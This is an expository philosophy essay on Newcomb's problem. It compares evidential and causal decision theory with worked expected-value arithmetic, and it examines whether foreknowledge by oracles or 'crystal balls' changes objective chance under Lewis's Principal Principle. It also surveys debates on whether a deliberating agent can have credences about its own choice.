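# Chance, counterfactual probability and rational choice when an agent's behaviour is reliably predicted

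## What is Newcomb's problem, and which probabilities does it involve?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. The usual advice is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an act by that outcome's probability, adding up the products, and choosing the act with the highest total. In most decisions, nobody has to ask which probability to use. The question becomes important when someone has already predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. The choice is then evidence about the past, and a probability that takes this evidence into account can be very different from one that reflects only what the choice would cause.

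Newcomb's problem is the best-known decision problem in which an agent's behaviour is reliably predicted. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers still disagree about the answer.

### The two boxes

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and wants as much money as possible. Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and knows that the predictor has almost always been right about other people in the same position.

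Nozick returned to the set-up in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a *Scientific American* column devoted to Nozick's comments on readers' letters. He suggested thinking of the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to test a theory of terrestrial psychology. Under a further rule, the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to leave the choice to a random event, such as a coin toss. Nozick put no figure on the predictor's accuracy and spoke only of the agent's "enormous confidence" in it. Later writers introduced percentages because they needed them for calculations; Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, use 90%.

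Nozick set out the payoffs in two ways. One table sorts them by what is in the opaque box:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whichever column the agent is in, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that an act *dominates* another when it does better however the uncertain matter has turned out, and in this table two-boxing dominates. The other table sorts the same four payoffs by whether the predictor got it right:

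| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither act dominates, and an agent who is nearly sure of being in the left-hand column seems to face a choice between a million and a thousand. According to Gardner's column, 89 of the first 148 readers' letters to the magazine favoured taking only the opaque box and 37 favoured taking both. The other 22 proposed some way of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible.

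### Credence, chance, and two ways of supposing an act

The word "probability" can stand for several things in this story, and the disputes about it turn on keeping them apart.

*Credence* is an agent's degree of belief in something, from 0 to 1. An agent who thinks rain is exactly as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain.

*Objective chance* is the probability an event has at a given time because of how the world is, whatever anyone believes. A fair coin about to be tossed has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, even if an onlooker is certain that it has two heads. Chances change over time. Once the coin has landed heads, the chance of heads is 1.

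*Conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another is the case. It is defined as P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A) when P(A) is above zero. Suppose that out of every 100 days in a town, it rains on 30, people have their umbrellas up on 30, and both happen on 27. The probability of rain given umbrellas is then 0.27/0.30, or 0.9.

*Counterfactual probability* is the probability that something would be the case if a certain act were done. Suppose an advertiser in the same town considers handing out umbrellas one day and getting everyone to open them. The probability that it would be raining if the advertiser did so is 0.3, the same as on any other day, because opening umbrellas doesn't affect the weather.

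Credence and chance are two kinds of probability. Conditional and counterfactual probability involve two ways of supposing that something is so, and both ways apply to credence and to chance. For example, there are conditional credences and conditional chances, and an agent can be more or less confident about what an act would bring about.

Newcomb's problem involves several kinds of probability. The agent has some credence that the million is in the box. The predictor has already either put it there or left it out, so the objective chance that it is there is 1 or 0, though the agent can't tell which. The agent hasn't chosen yet, so the chance of one-boxing may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The conditional probability of the million given one-boxing is high, because one-boxing is strong evidence of what the predictor forecast. The problem also involves the counterfactual probability that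 the million would be there if the agent took one box.

### The two rules

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected value using probabilities conditional on the act. Where S stands for each of the possible states of the world in turn, and v(A, S) for the value of doing act A in state S, the quantity to maximise is

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) × v(A, S).

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected value using probabilities of what the act would bring about. In its simplest version the quantity is

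U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × v(A, S),

where "A > S" abbreviates "if A were done, S would be the case". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed this formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, with Newcomb's problem in view, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. Gibbard and Harper described V as a measure of how welcome the news of an act would be, and U as a measure of how well the act serves the agent's goals.

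EDT and CDT usually assign an act the same expected value. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student is 90% confident of passing after studying and 20% confident of passing without it. If the student studies, and so has no fun, passing is worth 1 and failing −8. If the student has fun instead, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. These sums use conditional probabilities, as EDT requires. But if the student's figures reflect only the effect of studying on exam results, 0.9 is also the probability that the student would pass if they studied, and a follower of CDT can use the same numbers.

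In Newcomb's problem, the probability of a counterfactual can differ from the corresponding conditional probability. Taking one box doesn't cause the predictor to have forecast one-boxing. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the probability of "if the agent took one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing" is the probability that the forecast was one-boxing. "If the agent took both boxes, the forecast would have been one-boxing" has the same probability. But the conditional probability that the forecast was one-boxing is much higher given that the agent takes one box than given that the agent takes both.

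CDT has other formulations, partly because "if A were done, S would be the case" is awkward where chance is involved. There may be no fact, for example, about how an untossed coin would have landed. In 1981, Lewis instead had the agent divide its credence among hypotheses about how everything it cares about depends causally on its acts, and average the value of each act over those hypotheses. This gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem. Gallow points out in *Decision and Foreknowledge* that Lewis's version in effect uses the objective chance of each result given the act, at the time of choice, to measure what the act would bring about. On that version, a claim about chances can change what an agent ought to do.

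### The arithmetic

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, and let value be proportional to money. An agent who follows EDT reasons that if it takes one box, the probability of the million is 0.99, and that if it takes both, the probability of the million is 0.01:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing is ahead by $979,000, and it would take a very bad predictor to reverse the order. Write R for the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing has the higher evidential value when

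R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000.

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R. Adding 1,000,000R to both sides gives 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, so R > 0.5005, and a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. The cut-off is this low because the million is a thousand times the guaranteed $1,000. With M dollars at stake in the opaque box and K in the transparent one, the same steps give R > (M + K)/(2M). If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would need to be right more than 75% of the time.

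Many of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* worked out the figure of 0.5005 themselves. In Gardner's column, Nozick adds that it applies only to someone who maximises expected money, or whose utility is linear in money over this range. The cut-off is different for anyone to whom the first thousand dollars matters more than a thousand added to a million.

The calculation also depends on what "right 99% of the time" means. It needs the probability of the forecast given the act. The predictor must have expected 99% of the agents who take one box to do so, and likewise for those who take both. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with noticing, in 1975, that the phrase is more naturally read the other way round, as the probability of the act given the forecast. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for only 100 of 10,000 players, and 99% of the forecasts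 of each kind are correct. Then 99 of those 100 players take one box, and so do 99 of the 9,900 who were expected to take both. Only half of these 198 one-boxers find the million. EDT still favours one box, but with an expected value of $500,000 instead of $990,000.

None of this makes any difference to the ranking under CDT. Let q be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. Because neither act would alter the contents, q goes into both sums:

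U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 whatever q is. The totals depend on q, which in turn depends on what the agent expects itself to do. If the agent is 99% confident that it will take one box, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, then q is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.9802.

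| Agent's credence that it will take one box | Credence that the million is there (q) | U(one box) | U(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9802 | $980,200 | $981,200 |
| 0.50 | 0.5000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | $19,800 | $20,800 |

An agent who follows CDT may therefore be almost sure that the opaque box is empty, expect to get little more than $1,000, and still prefer two-boxing.

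Each of the two payoff tables suits one of the two rules. Reasoning from such a table is sound only if its columns are independent of the acts; otherwise the student above could argue that, pass or fail, it is more fun not to study. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the split between the theories to two meanings of "independent". Whether the predictor was right is *probabilistically* independent of the act, since the probability is 0.99 either way, so a follower of EDT can accept the table with those columns. A follower of CDT can't, because the forecast has already been made and the agent's act makes it right or wrong. Whether the million is in the box is *causally* independent of the act, so a follower of CDT can accept the table with those columns, but a follower of EDT can't, because the two are far from probabilistically independent.

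### Prediction and foreknowledge

Nozick's visiting student uses brain measurements to make a *prediction*, which is a forecast based on causes that precede the choice, such as the agent's character or, if the agent is a computer program, its code. *Foreknowledge* is knowledge of a future event that the event itself causes. Gallow knows that it will snow in Toronto next winter, but this isn't foreknowledge, because next winter's snow did not cause the belief. To illustrate foreknowledge, Gallow imagines an oracle, perhaps a time traveller or the owner of a working crystal ball, who learns about later events much as ordinary people learn about earlier ones. Such an oracle may be impossible, but Gallow argues that an agent could still have good reason to take seriously the possibility that it has met one.

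Nozick observes in Gardner's column that a forecaster could in principle predict decisions successfully by "seeing ahead" in time, without knowing their causes. A good record therefore doesn't settle whether a forecaster knows the causes or sees ahead, and the evidence might look the same to the agent either way.

The difference matters for chance. Suppose an engineer measures a bent coin and forecasts heads with 90% confidence. The bend that supports the forecast also gives heads its 0.9 chance, which would have been the same if nobody had measured the coin. Now suppose a time traveller saw a fair coin land heads and has come back to a moment before the toss. Nothing about the coin or the way it will be thrown favours heads, and a physicist who examined both would put the chance at 0.5. Yet the traveller's memory of heads is also part of the world before the toss, so there is a question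 about whether it bears on the chance. No such question arises for the engineer's forecast.

Even with ordinary prediction, the chance of any particular choice can't be inferred from the predictor's accuracy alone. A predictor might be right 99% of the time because every agent has a 0.99 chance of doing what it predicts. It could also be right 99% of the time if 98 agents in 100 are certain to act as predicted, while the other two have a 0.5 chance of making either choice and the predictor guesses one of them correctly.

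If an oracle with foreknowledge had filled the opaque box, the agent's choice would be one of the causes of its contents. The counterfactual probability of the million would then vary with the act, just as the conditional probability does, and CDT would also favour taking only the opaque box. The case is harder if the oracle tells the agent something about how the choice will turn out. According to Gallow, Lewis thought such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

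### Three questions in dispute

One factual dispute is whether the objective chance of an agent's choice changes when someone already knows, or can reliably predict, what the agent will choose. A person might hold that the chance must then be close to 1, or that the agent's own make-up and situation still determine it, and might answer differently for the brain scanner and the oracle.

Another question, about supposition, is whether the probability of what would happen if the agent chose an act can differ from the ordinary probability conditional on that act. The calculations above assumed that it can. If it cannot, U and V are always equal, and CDT and EDT give the same advice. The answer may depend on the answer to the question about chance, at least for those who follow Lewis in using the chances at the time of choice to measure what an act would bring about.

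The last question, about rationality, is which of the two probabilities should guide the choice when they differ. Someone can accept that taking one box would do nothing to put a million dollars in it, accept all of the arithmetic for CDT, and still think that the agent should take one box.

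## Does foreknowledge of a choice change its objective chance?

When a reliable time traveller announces that a fair coin will land heads, philosophers on both sides of the dispute about foreknowledge and chance agree that a listener should be very confident of heads. They disagree about whether the coin's chance of landing heads is still 0.5 or is now much higher. The dispute goes back to a principle connecting credence with chance that David Lewis published in 1980.

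### The Principal Principle

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis leads up to the principle with questions about a coin that will be tossed at noon. Someone who is sure that the coin has a 50% chance of heads, and knows nothing else relevant, should believe in heads to degree 50%. Lewis then adds evidence that seems to favour heads: the coin's centre of mass is off to one side, it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and duplicates of it land heads about 90% of the time. Most people who learned this would stop believing that the chance was 50%, but Lewis says that someone who remains sure of it should still believe in heads to degree 50%. The evidence bears on how the coin will land only by bearing on the chance, so it makes no difference to someone who has no doubt about the chance.

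By the afternoon, the coin has landed and a fairly reliable witness has reported heads. The same person should now have a credence in heads close to 100%, while still being sure that the chance just before noon was 50%.

The Principal Principle covers both answers:

C(A | X and E) = x.

Here X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any *admissible* evidence compatible with X. C is a reasonable initial credence function, meaning the degrees of belief that a reasonable agent could have before learning anything. Someone who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighted by their credence in each. In Lewis's example, a person has credence 0.27 that the chance of heads is 0.5, 0.22 that it is 0.35, and 0.51 that it is 0.8, so their credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8, or 0.62.

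Evidence is admissible if it affects credence in an outcome only by affecting credence about the outcome's chance. The off-centre mass is admissible, but the witness's report is not. Lewis gave no general definition, and Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, objected that the principle's content therefore depends on a notion philosophers disagree about. Lewis did say that information about history up to the time in question is generally admissible, as is information about how chances depend on history.

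Lewis added that historical information is admissible only "as a rule". If the past contains seers, or time travellers who have watched later coin tosses, then some facts about the past reveal how chance events will turn out. Lewis set this exception aside. Hall (1994), in *Correcting the guide to objective chance*, called such exceptions "crystal balls". Spencer (2020), in *No Crystal Balls*, explains that the world contains a crystal ball whenever the present contains information about parts of the future that are still undetermined. Magical tea leaves would count, and so would the neural states of a time traveller who never speaks.

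### One announcement, two accounts of the chance

Let the coin be fair, and let the oracle be right 99% of the time, whichever way the coin is going to land. The oracle announces heads. Before the announcement, the listener's credence that the coin would land heads and the oracle would say so was 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The credence that the coin would land tails and the oracle would wrongly say heads was 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The credence in heads after the announcement should therefore be

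0.495 / (0.495 + 0.005) = 0.99.

Nobody in the dispute objects to this calculation. Gallow holds that the chance of heads is still 0.5. On this view, the announcement is inadmissible evidence, because it raises the listener's credence from 0.5 to 0.99 without changing their belief about the chance. Gallow attributes a different view to Hall, Meacham and Spencer, that a listener who takes the oracle to know the result should think the chance is no longer 0.5. The announcement is then admissible, because it changes the listener's credence by changing what they should believe about the chance.

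Someone who thinks that the chance of heads has changed could think it is now either 1 or 0, rather than exactly 0.99. It is 1 if the oracle really saw the future, and 0 in the one case in a hundred where the oracle saw wrongly. The average is still 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

The original chance matters on either account. If the coin had been biased, with a 0.1 chance of heads, the same announcement from the same oracle would have justified a credence in heads of 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009), or about 0.92. Gallow holds that the listener is combining a chance of 0.1 with news from another source, while the other side holds that the chance was 0.1 before the oracle spoke and that the listener should now expect it to be about 0.92.

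*Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) describes the choice between Lewis and Hall as a trade-off. Lewis can leave the coin's chance unchanged but has to allow exceptions to the Principal Principle, while Hall needs no exceptions but has to accept strange chances wherever there is a crystal ball. They agree about what to believe, so no bet on the coin could show which of them is right.

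### Chance as an expert

Price reports that Hall thinks of chance as an expert whose opinion an agent should adopt. People usually defer to a weather forecaster, but someone who sees a storm the forecaster has missed has good reason not to. If chance is an expert who already has all the evidence that exists at the time, nobody can have evidence that the expert lacks, so no evidence is inadmissible.

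*Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* similarly proposes that the chances at a time are the credences of a perfect reasoner who knows every relevant truth about the past and present. One argument for this is that two forecasters who put the probability of rain at 0.9 and 0.8 disagree, which they wouldn't if each were only reporting a personal degree of belief. There must therefore be something both are trying to get right, and the paper proposes that it is the credence the facts warrant. Further truths about the past or present can't change a chance of this kind, because the perfect reasoner has already taken them into account.

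If chance is the best opinion available, it must take the oracle's announcement of heads into account. Otherwise the chance of heads would still be 0.5 after the announcement, and a perfect reasoner who had heard it and knew the oracle's record would be no more confident of heads than of tails, even though an ordinary listener would be right to be 99% confident of heads.

In *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, Meacham (2010) reaches the same conclusion from a version of the principle that Lewis derived. In this version, the chance of A at a time equals the reasonable initial credence in A given H, the complete history of the world up to that time, and T, the complete theory of how chances depend on history. This version has no admissibility clause, and Meacham, following Hall, argues that it doesn't need one, although many philosophers have thought that it does because of crystal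 balls.

Suppose that the chance of heads is 0.5 and that H includes the fact that an infallible ball has shown heads. T and H then entail that the coin will land heads, so any reasonable initial credence in heads given T and H is 1. By Lewis's formula the chance is also 1, which contradicts the supposition that it is 0.5. Now suppose that the ball is fallible but someone believes it to be infallible. If that person knows T and H, which together imply that the chance is 0.5, then a credence of 1 in heads is irrational, and Meacham sees no need for an exception to excuse it.

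The proof for the infallible ball depends on what "infallible" means. A ball might be infallible because the laws of nature guarantee that whatever it shows will happen. Meacham's conclusion is then hard to reject, since the future is settled once the image appears. But a ball might also be infallible only in the sense that it never in fact makes a mistake, and whether that is true depends partly on how the coin lands. Lewis warned against counting such descriptions as history. If we say at 11:58 that Fred was "mortally wounded", we are saying something about his later death, even though we use the past tense. "The oracle saw the coin land heads" is similar. Strictly, the only part of this that belongs to the history before the toss is that the oracle had a certain experience and spoke certain words, which doesn't entail heads.

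When the oracle is right only 99% of the time, its announcement doesn't entail the choice, so Meacham's second argument is the relevant one. According to that argument, a person who knew the whole history, including the announcement, and knew that the chance was 0.5 would be irrational to have a credence of 0.99. Gallow would deny this. Under Lewis's formula, such a person is irrational because all history is treated as admissible, but someone who thinks the announcement leaves the chance unchanged rejects that assumption.

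### Chance as a physical tendency

Another natural view is that chance is a tendency in the physical world. Loewer describes "dynamical" chances, which the laws of physics assign to a system's possible futures based on its present state. Spohn calls an event chancy if its past partially determines it, to some specific degree. On this view, a coin's chance of landing heads depends on its shape, how hard someone flips it, the air around it and the surface below.

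Suppose two coin tosses are exactly alike, except that an oracle in the next room has seen how one of the coins will land and tells nobody. If foreknowledge changes the chance, the two coins have different chances of landing heads even though the same things act on both. This seems wrong if a chance is a tendency to produce a result.

The wording of Spohn's definition matters here because the oracle's announcement belongs to the coin's past but doesn't help to determine how the coin lands. Instead, the landing determines the announcement. *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* makes a related objection to the tendency theory. People speak of the chance that it rained yesterday given that the lawn is wet, but a wet lawn has no tendency to produce rain the day before, so the theory can't explain what they mean. This may be a weakness in a general theory of chance, but it is what Gallow's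 verdict on the oracle requires. The announcement is an effect of the toss, as the wet lawn is an effect of the rain, except that the announcement comes before its cause.

Under the Principal Principle, a person should follow the chances unless they have evidence that overrides them, so the principle is useful only if they can recognise such evidence. *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* proposes a physical test, on which only information about the future that can't be derived from events in the person's past light cone overrides the chances. These are the events from which light could have reached the person by now, and the derivation uses the dynamical laws and a standard statistical assumption about the world's initial conditions.

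The test also suggests a limit to the tendency view. Gallow imagines an oracle whose eyes have receptors for tachyons, hypothetical particles that travel faster than light. If there were laws about such particles, a physicist might infer the result of the coming toss from the state of the oracle's eyes. The chance of each result would then depend partly on the oracle's state, at least if the laws apply to the whole room and not just to the coin. A chance of 0.5 is easiest to defend when the laws that govern the coin don't involve the oracle.

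### Spencer's case against crystal balls

Spencer argues against the belief, common among philosophers, that crystal balls are possible even if none exist. The argument begins with the rule that an agent's credences should match its expectations of the present chances. Spencer calls this rule the *Present Principle*. It is simpler than Lewis's principle because the agent doesn't have to sort its evidence into admissible and inadmissible.

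A crystal ball would be a counterexample to the Present Principle, because an agent who consulted one could know that the present chance of heads was 0.5 and still be right to have a credence of 0.99. The principle can therefore be correct only if crystal balls are impossible, as Spencer argues they are. This conclusion would also protect causal decision theory, because it would rule out the crystal-ball cases in which critics such as Andy Egan and Huw Price think the theory recommends a bad choice.

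Gallow reports that, on Spencer's view, foreknowledge that a coin will land tails makes the chance of heads zero. An oracle could still predict the toss correctly, but once it knew the outcome, that outcome would no longer be a matter of chance. The oracle would therefore not be a crystal ball, which must give information about something that the present chances leave open.

The Present Principle's simplicity can't establish this by itself, because a simple rule may have exceptions. One argument for it uses Lewis's account of how chances change over time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad luck, 78% at 11:45, and 100% on arrival at 11:49. At each stage, the new chance is the old chance conditional on everything that has happened in between.

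Applied to the oracle, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before the oracle speaks, the chance of heads is 0.5.
2. The oracle is reliable, so the chance of heads *conditional on the oracle's announcing heads* is 0.99.
3. A later chance is the earlier chance conditional on what has happened since.
4. The oracle announces heads, and nothing else relevant happens.
5. The chance of heads is therefore now 0.99.

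A listener with a credence of 0.99 is then simply following the present chance, and the oracle is not a crystal ball.

One way to resist the argument is to deny step 2 and say that the objective chances of the coin and the oracle are independent. The oracle then has a 0.5 chance of being right each time, and its chance of being right at least 99 times in 100 is 101/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10²⁹. Price remarks, about a similar correlation between a fair coin and a person's bets, that the world is full of unlikely conjunctions, and that this one is odd only because someone knows of it in advance. That is true, but if the oracle's record were a coincidence, it would give a listener who has seen nothing else no reason to trust the next announcement.

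Step 3 is a better step to challenge. Lewis derived the rule about changing chances from the Principal Principle by assuming that all historical information is admissible. An oracle calls that assumption into question, so using the rule to show that the announcement changes the chance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Someone who thinks of chances as tendencies can say that a coin's chance changes when something affects how it will land, such as a gust of wind, but not when an effect of its landing occurs before it lands. On this view, however, Lewis's simple rule no longer holds in every case, so its defenders would need another account of which past events change a chance, and that account would have to mention causes.

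The impossibility of crystal balls follows fairly easily if chance is the opinion of an expert with all the present evidence, but it doesn't follow if chance is a tendency. The argument can't settle which of these chance is, and Lewis's writings support both views. He thought that guiding credence was central to what chance is, which favours the expert view, but he also held that a coin or an atom has its chance whatever anyone believes about it.

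### An oracle and a reader of character

In Newcomb's problem, the event is a choice. An agent is about to take one box or two, and someone who is right 99% of the time says the agent will take one.

Suppose first that the forecaster is a psychologist who has studied the agent's character. Half of the people who face the problem have a settled disposition that gives them a 0.99 chance of taking one box, and the other half have a 0.01 chance. An observer who doesn't know the agent's disposition has a credence of 0.5 that the agent will take one box. The psychologist does know, and tells the observer that the agent is disposed to take one box. The observer's credence rises to 0.99, but the agent's chance of one-boxing was already 0.99, as with the engineer's bent coin. The report is admissible evidence, so the two sides don't disagree about this case.

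Suppose instead that the objective chance of each choice is 0.5, and that the forecaster is an oracle with foreknowledge. The observer's credence again rises from 0.5 to 0.99, but for a different reason.

| | Chance of one-boxing before the report | Chance after the report | Observer's credence after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Oracle, if foreknowledge moves the chance | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
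| Oracle, if it does not | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

A good record is evidence about people's chances if the forecaster relies on causes, but it may not be if the forecaster sees ahead. A forecaster who studies character cannot do better than the chances allow. If an agent has a 0.7 chance of one-boxing, the best forecast is "one box", which has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the chance is 0.5, no forecast has more than an even chance of being right. A psychologist who can expect to be right about 99% of people must be dealing mostly with people whose choices were close to certain when the forecast was made. An oracle could have the same record with people who each had a 0.5 chance of one-boxing until the oracle arrived.

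Either forecaster might also change the chance by telling the agent the prediction. A contrary agent who hears "you will take one box" may become more likely to take both. The announcement influences the agent causally, just as advice or a threat would, so everyone can agree that the chance has changed. The philosophical dispute is about cases where the forecaster doesn't tell the agent.

### Whether the agent had a chance of choosing otherwise

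Once the agent has taken one box, as forecast, its chance of taking both is zero, and it would be zero without the forecast too. So the question of whether the agent *had* a chance of choosing otherwise is about some time before the choice.

In the psychologist case, the option had a 0.01 chance of being chosen, both before and after the forecast. The chance was that small because of the agent's character, and it would have been the same if the psychologist had made no forecast.

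In the oracle case, someone who thinks foreknowledge doesn't change the chance can say the agent had a 0.5 chance of taking both boxes right up to the moment of choice. An observer could be 99% sure the agent wouldn't take both and still think it had an even chance of doing so. This sounds odd, but people say much the same about the past. Someone who saw a fair coin land heads yesterday is sure it didn't land tails, but still says it had an even chance of landing tails.

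If foreknowledge does move the chance, the agent had a 0.5 chance of taking both boxes until the oracle arrived, and should expect that chance to have been about 0.01 afterwards. The agent may have lost most of its chance of choosing otherwise without noticing, because of something the oracle remembered but did not say. This need not be alarming, because nothing has begun to push the agent towards one box. The oracle's knowledge comes from the choice, and the agent still makes the choice for its own reasons. On the expert view, a small chance of choosing otherwise means that there is already strong evidence about what the agent will do.

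Salmón discusses a principle on which an outcome has a positive chance at a time only if it could come about given the same history up to that time and the same chance. A very reliable oracle presents no difficulty, because it could say "one box" and the agent could still take both, with everything before the choice unchanged. An oracle that *cannot* be wrong is harder to accommodate. If it is impossible for the oracle to say "one box" and the agent to take both, then by this principle the agent had no chance of taking both once the oracle had said "one box", even if chance is understood as a tendency. The principle is open to dispute, and Salmón criticises even its weaker consequence that whatever has a positive chance is possible. But someone who accepts the principle and wants to say that the agent still had a chance of taking both boxes has to allow that the oracle could have been mistaken.

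## What probabilities can a free choice have?

An observer can be 99% confident that an agent will take one box. It is less clear whether the agent can have such a credence about itself while it is still making up its mind. Some philosophers hold that it can't, or shouldn't. Others allow such credences but think a real choice must be independent of anything a predictor knew beforehand. On that view, EDT would recommend two-boxing, just as CDT does.

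### Credences about one's own choice

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent choosing among several options doesn't give any of them a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it doesn't give them probabilities at all. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the main defenders of the strong thesis.

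Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that an agent's credences about its own acts play no part in deciding what to do. The agent considers what each act would lead to and how much it would like the results, then does what it likes best, however improbable that act was. In summer, someone might say they are very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn takes this as a prediction about circumstances, namely that the weather probably won't be warm enough and nobody is likely to offer them 1,000 marks for doing it. The remark is out of place once the person has to decide whether to put the shorts on.

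Philosophers often measure a credence by the odds at which someone would bet. Spohn also argued that these odds don't measure credence when the bet is on the bettor's own act. Rabinowicz illustrates this with an agent that would need to gain more than 4 units of value to do A instead of B. It should buy a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, because it can then do A and gain 5. It should refuse a bet on A that costs 4 and pays 6, because it would gain only 2. Both bets have the same odds, so the odds can't explain why the agent should buy one and refuse the other.

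A ban on credences about acts would extend to much else. Spohn points out that if an agent has a credence in some event, and the event is more probable given one act than given another, the agent's credence in the act follows by algebra. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time about both kinds of agent,

P(one box) = (P(million) − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01).

An agent whose credence in the million is 0.9802 must therefore have a credence of 0.99 that it will take one box. If it can't have a credence about its choice, it can't have one about the contents of the box either. A follower of CDT would then have no q for calculating expected utilities, although it could still see that two-boxing dominates.

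Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the strong thesis differently. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or $1, and someone offers the agent a bet that pays $10 if it takes the $100. The agent should be willing to pay any price up to $10, because it can guarantee a win by taking the $100. If this price measures its credence, the agent is certain that it will take the $100. But Levi also holds a version of the weak thesis, on which an act is an option only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility. Taking the $1 is then no longer an option, and the rule "take the larger sum" has nothing left to rule out. Since this would happen in every decision, Levi gives up credences about one's current options to keep the principles of rational choice from becoming empty.

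Levi claims only that such credences are useless to an agent in deliberation, not that an agent who has them must contradict itself. He still concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. The usual description gives the probability of the choice given the forecast. To get from this to the probability of the forecast given the choice, an agent needs unconditional probabilities for the forecasts, and these fix the probability of its own choice. The objection doesn't apply if the agent knows directly how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for people who go on to one-box. Rabinowicz argues that conditional probabilities of this kind could be enough for EDT, even if the acts themselves had no probability.

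Both betting arguments assume that an agent's credences are the prices at which it would bet, and the critics reject this. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives the example of being highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but much less confident once he has accepted a bet that pays a million dollars if he does. The bet interferes with his falling asleep, as a bet on one's own choice interferes with the choice. Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting rate for its options, but concludes from this that credences aren't always betting rates.

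Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could reveal the agent's credence. The agent is asked to commit to trading a $10 bet on its act at a set price, without knowing whether it will buy or sell. At a price of $7, an agent with a credence of 0.7 expects to break even either way. With a credence of 0.6 it would expect to lose $1 as a buyer, and with a credence of 0.8 it would expect to lose $1 as a seller. An agent that guards against the worse possibility will therefore accept only if its credence is 0.7. The arrangement would be hard to set up, but it shows that such a credence could still have some connection with behaviour.

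Hájek also disputes Levi's claim that the better option would be the only one left. An agent can be sure that it will choose rationally without yet knowing what the rational choice is, and it can be sure that it won't do something it is able to do.

There are also positive reasons to allow these credences. People know what they chose in the past and can notice slight inclinations that nobody else can detect. Hájek finds it odd that onlookers with worse evidence could have a credence about someone's choice when that person could not. The strong thesis has strange effects on other beliefs too. Suppose someone is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and is sure that their spouse will worry if and only if they go to Iraq. If the strong thesis is true, they can't have any credence about whether their spouse will worry while they are still deliberating.

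Spohn's claim that these credences serve no purpose doesn't depend on betting. Rabinowicz replies that an agent might sensibly spend less time considering options it is unlikely to choose. An agent's growing inclination towards an act can also change its beliefs about the world, and so change which act looks best. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, is closer to Spohn on this point. In *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002), he holds that beliefs about one's own acts play no part in justifying them, but that being able to form such beliefs while deliberating is essential to agency.

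*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) says that "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning, but that nobody needs to ban credences about acts to prevent it, because neither EDT nor CDT uses an act's probability to calculate its value. The claim is right about EDT. Under CDT, an agent's credence about its act can affect the calculation indirectly in Newcomb's problem, because it affects the agent's credence that the million is there.

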